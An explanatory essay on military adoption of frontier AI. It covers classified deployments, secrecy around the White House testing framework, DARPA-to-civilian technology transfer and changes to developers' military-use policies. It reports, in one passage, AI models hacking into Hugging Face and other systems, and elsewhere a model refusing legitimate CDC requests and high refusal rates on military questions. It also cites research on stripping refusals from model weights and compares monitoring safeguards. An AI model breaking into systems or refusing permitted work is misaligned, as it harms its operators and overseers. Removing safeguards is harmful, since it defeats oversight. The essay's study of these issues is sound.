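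OpenAI was answering critics of the deal, so it had a reason to sound reassuring. Its classifiers and cleared researchers should still catch more than a written policy would. A classifier can spot a request to choose a target, but it will have more trouble telling whether location records belong to Americans, and it cannot track a summary after an officer copies it into another system. The researchers with clearances may also be unable to describe what they saw to the colleagues who train the next model, so a flaw that appears in military use could remain in later versions.

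The Pentagon also can't see everything that training put into a model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that two judges at a hearing in May raised the Pentagon's concern that Anthropic's model, Claude, is opaque, as all such models are. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". If so, testing before deployment would have to start again with each new model. The developer knows more about the training but may see nothing of how the military uses the model, which the military itself can see.

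If something goes wrong on such a network, the command involved usually investigates first. The inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and congressional committees can also investigate, but the developer depends on its customer for access. After the school strike in Minab, the public learned about the Maven system's role from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

Civilian incidents can be easier to disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Neither company needed a military customer's permission to disclose these incidents.

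### What the senators asked

The March 2026 U.S. Senate letters asked about reporting misuse to company leaders who lack security clearances. Such reporting is awkward for both sides, because an engineer who is allowed to say only that there is a problem gives a chief executive very little to act on.

The senators also asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use of its models, and whether its contract limited such disclosure. They raised the Pentagon's concern as well, asking whether the company's usage policy gave it special means to "second-guess" or impede military decisions. The companies could send details of their models and networks by classified courier, so the senators were not demanding that everything become public.

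On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It cited the volume of use as evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use".

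Warren (2026) asked for the full text of the agreements and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information and compares the accuracy of rival models. Reflection puzzled her in particular, because it had not yet released a model to the public.

The letters show that senators could not find out how strong the safeguards are, at least by asking the Pentagon in public, but they do not show that the safeguards are weak. Some contract documents have since come out under freedom-of-information law. OpenAI had already published passages of its own contract in February, so the Pentagon evidently does not regard every term as a secret that could help an enemy.

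### Commercial secrets and dangerous findings

AI companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to the military. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition and safety. Frontier developers had barely begun to work for the Pentagon then, so military contracts cannot explain why they started publishing less.

A trade secret can obstruct someone trying to replicate a result as much as a classified file can. But a company can decide to release its own trade secrets, show them to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, or disclose them under pressure from a regulator. It cannot release material the government has classified, even if its managers and all its safety staff want to.

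Sometimes a developer holds back a model or a finding because it could help people do harm. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from public use over safety concerns, and describes a new class of models that find security flaws with extraordinary speed. Computer security has a well-tested routine for handling such information. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. The secrecy ends on a known date, and the maker can use the information to protect people in the meantime.

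Outsiders often cannot tell which motive is at work, because "safety" is also a respectable reason for hiding something from a competitor.

### The White House's unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, involves all three kinds of secrecy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", under terms that protect intellectual property and may forbid disclosure. Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does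 not authorise a licensing requirement.

On 4 August the White House discussed the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not plan to publish the framework, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the subject of the discussion as secret safety measures. The reports show that the companies reviewed the framework, but not that they agreed to any particular measure.

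Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government offices for the documents on 1 September. It supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects, in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly". It later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still did not know which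 models the framework covered.

Outsiders lost another source of information when officials told the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources. By November, officials at the unit had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said this raised concerns about their independence.

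A developer can be subject to this framework without a defence contract, so military funding did not create it. But under the order, a military agency decides which civilian models count as covered, using a procedure that the public cannot read. Just Security points out that the government and a developer could restrict a covered model to "trusted partners" indefinitely.

### Which secrets protect the public

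Defenders of the framework's secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. National security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that had the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a criminal could use them to work out which attacks are worth trying. Similarly, if the Pentagon published every flaw in its targeting software, an enemy could exploit them.

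Secrecy seems harder to justify for the program's rules than for its tests. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the government will review their models.

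A Semafor columnist contrasted the framework with government approval of medicines and cars, which does not rely on secret methods, but suspected that officials had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to test these models well. If so, secrecy still does harm by keeping out researchers who could help improve the tests.

The Pentagon also acknowledges that officials classify too much. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI software to manage classification decisions. In the memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), he blamed existing procedures for "incorrect classifications" and for keeping vital data from other parts of the military. An Air Force notice mentions frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The software might correct some of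 these mistakes, but Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security warned that it could also make new ones faster.

Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can piece together a secret from harmless-looking fragments, so even a modest disclosure requires judgement. For example, the Pentagon could keep the engineer's aerial photographs secret and publish only how often the model mistakes a hospital for a barracks. Both an enemy and the aid organisations that run field hospitals would learn something from that figure.

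## How capabilities move between military and civilian use

Secrecy slows the spread of knowledge from military projects, but it has never kept military and civilian AI separate. Engineers change employers, laboratories turn research code into products, and a software company can sell the same model to an insurer and an army. The ARPANET, ARPA's experimental network of 1969, grew into the internet. Two later DARPA projects led to a voice assistant and commercial driverless cars. Since 2024, language models built for the public have moved in the other direction, onto classified military networks.

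### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA started the Personalized Assistant that Learns programme to develop software that could do an executive assistant's work, such as sorting e-mail, arranging meetings and preparing documents, and improve by watching its user. SRI, which had separated from Stanford in 1970, ran the programme's CALO project. CALO's chief architect, Adam Cheyer, says in a sidebar to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) that more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities took part. That history is well informed but not neutral, because DARPA supported it, Ron Brachman ran the agency's computing office when the programme began, and Dave Gunning managed the programme.

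University groups did basic research on learning, speech and reasoning, and SRI combined the most useful results into one assistant. Another part of the programme adapted it for commanders in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Each year the assistant had to pass a test of how much it improved after a week of learning. Brachman and colleagues write that working to pass these tests was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but that it also led to new insights.

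Only part of this system reached the public. Cheyer used the full system every day and built lighter versions of it, including Active Ontologies, a toolkit for assembling an assistant from ready-made components. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI paid for an iPhone prototype and then set up a company, Siri Inc., which used the toolkit to build Siri and released it as a free app in 2010. A few weeks later Steve Jobs called the founders and persuaded them to sell the company and join Apple, which built Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

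Cheyer believes today's assistants would not exist without DARPA. His own career is good evidence that this is true of Siri. The wider claim is harder to support, because Google already offered voice search on phones in 2008, and some kind of assistant would probably have followed.

### From desert races to driverless taxis

DARPA offered prizes for driverless vehicles. In 2000, Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. DARPA's previous attempt, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, had crossed open country at up to 5 kilometres an hour before the agency cancelled it in 1988.

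| Contest | Course | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | $1 million | 106 teams applied and 15 reached the final; none got further than nine miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert in Nevada | $2 million | Stanford's car, Stanley, won from an original field of 195 teams |
| 2007 | Urban streets with traffic | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | Six teams finished, led by Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Virginia Tech |

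Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, counts five finishers in 2005, although the main text of the same history gives both four and six. He credits the win largely to machine learning, which Stanley's software used before and during the race.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was in the crowd that day. A few years later he persuaded Thrun to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team had competed in the contests, including Chris Urmson, who had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007; Michael Montemerlo, who had been in charge of Stanley's software; and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a riderless motorcycle.

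DARPA paid out $5.5 million in prizes, about half of what it had initially given one contractor, Martin Marietta, for the land vehicle. This comparison makes the contests look less expensive than they were, because it leaves out the cost of running them and whatever the teams and their sponsors spent. But the prizes brought together people whom a company could later hire as a group. The military had gained less from them by Congress's 2015 deadline, when its combat vehicles still had crews while Google's cars were driving themselves around California.

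Driverless taxis needed safety methods that the contests had not developed. Stanley had a wireless emergency stop, which suits a closed course where officials can keep people out of the way. On public streets, a car encounters children and cyclists who have not agreed to take part in a trial. Google kept trained drivers behind the wheel for years while it gathered its own evidence.

### From a public chatbot to a classified network

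Companies now pay for most AI development, so the Pentagon needs them as suppliers. The military lawyer Andrew Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). He found that they generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

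Anthropic released its model Claude to the public in March 2023. In November 2024 Claude reached a classified network through two companies already operating there. Amazon provided the cloud computers, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, provided the platform through which officials would use the model. Palantir's system had Impact Level 6 accreditation, the Pentagon's approval for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) notes that software contractors need such accreditation for high-security work. Anthropic could rely on Palantir's accreditation instead of building its own classified system. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks.

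In its announcement, Palantir listed mostly office tasks, such as reviewing documents and finding patterns in large amounts of data. It said Claude would also help officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promoted the arrangement by citing an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Palantir's platform and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He promised the government the same advantage.

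In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026), Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said staff used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. This limits the direct harm a wrong answer can do, though an officer may still act on a bad summary.

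Meta opened its Llama models to the military in November 2024, shortly before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* mentions the two moves together, but they work differently. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but Meta's licence had banned military use. Once Meta made an exception for American agencies and their contractors, a contractor could train Llama on military documents using its own computers, without Meta running or monitoring anything. Reuters reported the same month that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence chatbot on an early version of Llama despite the ban.

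In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes drones and air-defence systems, to improve defences against hostile drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats to help operators interpret sensor data and respond faster. This work is closer to the use of force than document review is. An operator may have only seconds to check the software's output, and a mistake could bring down a friendly aircraft.

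### What developers adapt and what they do not retest

A public model needs changes before it is very useful to an intelligence analyst. Palantir's platform connects the model to the customer's own data. Anthropic also trained separate models, called Claude Gov, which national security agencies have used since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the Claude Gov models as better with classified information, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and less likely to refuse military requests.

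The access rules also changed, so that only people who work in classified settings can use Claude Gov. By January 2026, the usage policy for military work permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Without such changes, Claude can refuse an agency's requests. The order describes how the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

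A model can also become less useful when it moves from civilian to military use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The difference came largely from the tools around the model, so a developer's published test scores may poorly predict what a soldier can do with the same model.

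Safety tests have a similar limitation. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that its government models had been through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. Such testing is useful for hazards common to civilian and national security use, such as invented facts. It is less informative about work specific to Claude Gov, such as weighing conflicting intelligence reports, unless the tests include that work.

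Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, its staff and the cloud companies check the model's security and test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with people's answers and with baseline results. The district court found that Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this evaluation, though it responds to feedback. The results are not public, and it is unclear how closely the prompts match what officers later ask.

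Anthropic has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses it refused to allow. In its February 2026 statement, it argued that the guardrails needed for autonomous weapons "don't exist today". A customer who used Claude for either purpose would be relying on evidence from other tasks.

Researchers have started to write tests for military settings. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models, many of them small or old, on subjects such as rules of engagement and the treatment of detainees. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. The models rarely refused to answer, and the one that refused most often did so nine times, or 1.7 per cent of the time. But refusals tended to come on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire.

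*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates as high as 98.2 per cent on questions written by Army and special forces veterans, and shows that people who have a model's weights can remove most of its refusals. Refusal rates probably depend heavily on the questions asked. A model may explain the law on detainees but refuse a request about explosives, so a buyer who demands a low refusal rate has to specify which requests count.

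### Which safeguards survive a change of operator

The district court distinguishes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, monitors its use in real time, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. If someone asked for help tracking political protesters, the model might decline. If it complied, the monitoring system might detect the request and intervene. If that failed, Anthropic could still hold the customer to the contract, provided it found out about the request.

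| Safeguard | Where it resides | On Claude Gov | If another organisation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model | Present, with fewer refusals | Stays until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Live monitoring | The service around the model | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything | Disappears unless the new operator provides it |
| Usage policy | The contract | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically | Applies only if the new operator agrees to it |

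A model's trained behaviour is the safeguard that is hardest to lose by accident. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it from outside. The operator must install a newly trained model to get different behaviour. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded Llama's weights can retrain it.

The Pentagon had reason to see this durability as a risk, since nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will refuse, and an unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Lawfare describes the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases. However, the government conceded in the California case that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other black-box model. The same concern therefore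 applies to Claude's replacements, and only testing can reduce it.

Live monitoring depends on who runs the computers. OpenAI still runs its own classifiers under its 2026 agreement, so live monitoring can continue when the customer is a military. A contractor that downloads Llama gets no monitoring from Meta. The contractor can build its own, but it then decides what to look for in its own conduct.

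In 2026 the Pentagon also kept the same operator but changed the model. In September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude, and that the Maven system had switched months earlier. A month later Sankar said the replacement had caused no operational disruption (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Such a swap can leave the platform's passwords, permissions and records in place, but it replaces the behaviour Anthropic trained into Claude with the behaviour OpenAI or xAI trained into their own models.

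A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but staff take longer to change their habits. Kahn worried that people would still be checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Sankar's assurance does not settle this, partly because Palantir sells the platform and partly because a system can run smoothly while giving worse answers. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he did not compare their error rates.

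### Training data and the argument for separate military models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that general models can spread military capability without any defence contract. Governments have concentrated on the danger that AI might help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and have tried to contain it with rules about very large training runs and who may obtain a model's weights. The paper argues that this neglects AI's existing military uses in surveillance, intelligence and finding targets.

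Khlaaf and colleagues say that data is the important ingredient for those uses. Commercial models learn from vast collections of text and images that include personal information about civilians. Details that help a company target an advertisement can also help an army find a person. Researchers have shown that outsiders can extract some training data by querying a model, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect that data. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from training sets and governments to consider keeping military models separate from commercial ones.

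The paper's main examples are Lavender and two other systems that Israel used in Gaza, which relied on personal data to help select targets. The paper acknowledges that none of these was a general-purpose model, so they illustrate the danger of such data more than the role of chatbots. An intelligence service that wants location records can also buy them from a data broker, which is easier than extracting fragments from a model. A general model probably adds skill at sorting through names, photographs and messages that the service already has. If so, intelligence services do gain capability from public models, but removing personal data from training would only partly prevent this.

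Separate models would make it easier to trace where the data came from and who handled it. In 2023 the Navy's chief information officer cited "inherent security vulnerabilities" in advising against commercial models for operations. But Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model could still be inaccurate and leak its training data. It could also fall behind commercial models. Michael argues that the leading model changes every month or so, which is why he wants several suppliers. The Pentagon would have to spend heavily to build a model that matches theirs.

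Supporters of military adoption also make a political argument that if public models spread these capabilities anyway, a democracy should use them under its own laws rather than leave the advantage to governments that voters cannot remove. Hegseth has argued that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but objects that in a few cases, such as mass surveillance of citizens, AI could undermine the democracy it is supposed to defend.

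Using American models at home does not stop a foreign army from querying or downloading them, so this reply leaves much of the problem of spread unaddressed. It is stronger on who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Yet voters and legislators can only control uses they know about, and in July 2026 Senator Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the text of its AI agreements.

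## How developers' rules on military use changed, and how staff responded

Employees sometimes learn what a company is selling to the military before legislators do. In 2018 Google's staff used that knowledge to end a Pentagon contract, and the dispute led the company to write limits on military AI.

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It hired Google to help build software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System.

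Most of Google's staff heard about the contract in early 2018. In April thousands of them signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it, and in May dozens resigned, Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The signers argued that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to promise never to build warfare technology. Google replied that the military used its software only for "non offensive purposes", according to Hays (2024) in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*. But it soon confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, it published its AI Principles.

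Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, thought the protesters had considered only the lives the software might take. He said they should also have considered the soldiers and allies it might save.

In the principles, Google promised to weigh most risks case by case and go ahead where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It completely ruled out building weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

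Google pledged much less than the petition had asked for. It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It could even have argued that the pledge allowed Maven, since software that labels objects in a video is not mainly for injuring people. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

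The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications for the work, so the pledge may not have been decisive.

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from denying the services to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But because Google could not choose which ministries to serve, the pledge on surveillance and weapons was hard to apply.

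### How three developers rewrote their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned using OpenAI's services to "harm yourself or others", for instance by developing or using weapons, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed two days later.

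An OpenAI spokesperson first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. The spokesperson later added by e-mail that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the new policy would allow "these discussions". The second explanation is more informative, because a company can simplify its rules without removing a clear ban.

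Heidy Khlaaf, one of the critics The Intercept consulted, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Much of what armies do is legal, so a rule based on the law excludes little of it. Lucy Suchman, another of the critics, expected OpenAI to support military operations while saying that it did not build weapons, which she called "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo saw a commercial opening, since OpenAI could now sell the military help with interpreting data and writing code.

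OpenAI's old ban on military use may have had little effect. The company had previously declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork, judging by custom chatbots that The Intercept found.

Anthropic kept its general rules and made exceptions. From June 2024, its *Usage Policy* allowed contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", and left Anthropic to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic described the exceptions as "carefully calibrated" to allow beneficial uses by selected agencies. Anthropic still prohibited designing or using weapons, spreading disinformation, building censorship systems and conducting malicious cyber operations, according to *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence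 use*.

Hays treated this as part of the same shift as OpenAI's, in which companies revised their policies or made exceptions to them to allow defence work. But Anthropic's remaining limits mattered to its customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* contrasted the company's restrictions on domestic surveillance with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring", which might permit any monitoring that the law authorises. An exception in a private contract is harder for outsiders to follow than a change to a public page. By January 2026 Anthropic's military customers could use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

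Google removed its pledge on 4 February 2025. It explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. It also pointed to a global competition for AI leadership, said "democracies should lead", and said companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

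In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The principles also refer to international law and human rights. Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, and now did so for weapons too.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, thought this left no principle at all. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he argues that a principle has to bind people before they find a reason to break it. Demis Hassabis, who then ran the laboratory and had co-written the announcement, told staff that the principles had not changed. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because Google had removed the two promises that staff cared about most, although the method of weighing harms had arguably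 survived.

| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No developing or using weapons | Already working with DARPA; Anduril partnership in December 2024 |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | General usage policy | Exceptions for selected government agencies | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon in November 2024 |
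| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or norm-breaking surveillance | Human oversight; benefits weighed against risks | Pentagon agreement in July 2025; classified deal in April 2026 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No use to harm people or develop weapons | Targeting and offensive operations not ruled out | Classified deal already signed in February 2026 |

OpenAI's second change went further than its first. In October 2024 it still said its policies barred anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". The national security principles it published on 8 July 2026 do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or work on targeting. OpenAI calls for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the targeting process. It says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but that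 such judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

That is close to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI may have borrowed the standard from the Pentagon, its customer, or reached it independently. OpenAI's stated reason is that elected governments should make such decisions, rather than "a small group of private actors".

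### Whether the rule or the deal came first

In most of these cases, the company relaxed its rule some months before the main deal that the change allowed. Anthropic's exceptions came about five months before its partnership with Palantir, and Google dropped its pledge five months before its Pentagon agreement. The companies may have been preparing to sell to the military, but the timing would be much the same if their leaders had first changed their minds about defence, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine or competition with China, and then looked for customers.

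Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reports that OpenAI was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity when it deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. The project was defensive, but DARPA is a military agency, so the partnership fit poorly with the ban. The change therefore partly brought the rule into line with work the company had already begun.

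The 2026 principles came more than four months after the deal. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles also apply to the existing Pentagon agreement, and that the agreement's contractual restrictions are consistent with them. The company held listening sessions and involved staff from research, safety and policy teams. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped run the process. Staff could influence how OpenAI would judge later work, but the company had already signed its most contested contract.

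### Who the companies brought in

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and the board's safety and security committee in June 2024. He was a retired general who had run the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until that February. OpenAI wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity, and foreign spies do try to steal from AI companies.

In October OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, Palantir's chief information security officer, for the same job. Lazzaro (2024) conceded in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that this could be "just that—a new hire", but noted that it came as the company was moving towards defence work. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, had worked at the Pentagon.

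Anthropic made similar appointments. In 2025 Richard Fontaine joined the trust that helps choose the company's board. He runs the Center for a New American Security and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting new technology. It said they would not work on projects involving their employers or share information with those companies. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Officials must have been preparing the contract well before the ceremony, so the timing does not suggest that Weil's commission won it.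 But a company may find it harder to turn down Army work when one of its executives is an Army officer.

People with this background could change a safety culture without loosening any rule. A former head of the NSA will probably think first of a hostile state stealing a model, while an engineer who joined to work on medicine may worry more about what the company's own government will do with it. Both dangers are real, but a board has limited time to consider them. No public record shows how Nakasone or the others argued in particular decisions, so any claim about their influence on the policies is a guess.

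### What staff thought about defence work

Older surveys found more varied opinions of military work among AI researchers than the protests might suggest. In a study published in 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked AI professionals in American industry about defence work. Most felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, and they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian. The attractions included interesting problems and resources unavailable elsewhere, while discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the results put people off.

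In 2021, Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed having their own colleagues work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the frontier developers' defence contracts. Their questions also concerned separate projects, whereas an employee who improves a general model today contributes to its use in both logistics and targeting. A researcher who would accept one use but refuse the other can no longer easily contribute to only one.

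Some staff support defence work. Mulligan publicly defended OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, saying that critics paid too much attention to a few words in the contract. She thought it mattered more that the models ran only in the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into a weapon. Other supporters think American forces should have the best tools available. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership with the drone maker Anduril would help protect military personnel.

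Opinion among executives had shifted before these deals. One investor told Hays that a turning point came around 2022, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the essay "American Dynamism", which presented defence technology as support for the national interest. Hays also describes a business motive. AI companies had spent enormous sums and needed to show returns, and defence contracts can bring in money for years.

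Some supporters and opponents disagreed less than the public argument suggested. Turner did not want Google to refuse the Pentagon altogether, and the contract terms he drafted allowed missile defence. He objected to terms that let the customer decide everything else.

### The letters and the union effort

Google reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes when it bought the laboratory in 2014. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking the laboratory to end its involvement with military organisations. Managers answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Eight months later, Google dropped that pledge from its principles.

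In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over the deleted pledge and the company's ties to Israel. A union can protect people who would be afraid to complain alone. However, the British procedure for compelling an employer to recognise a union covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, not over whom the company sells to. To negotiate over that, staff would still have needed Google's agreement or a threat to stop work.

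The next round of letters followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

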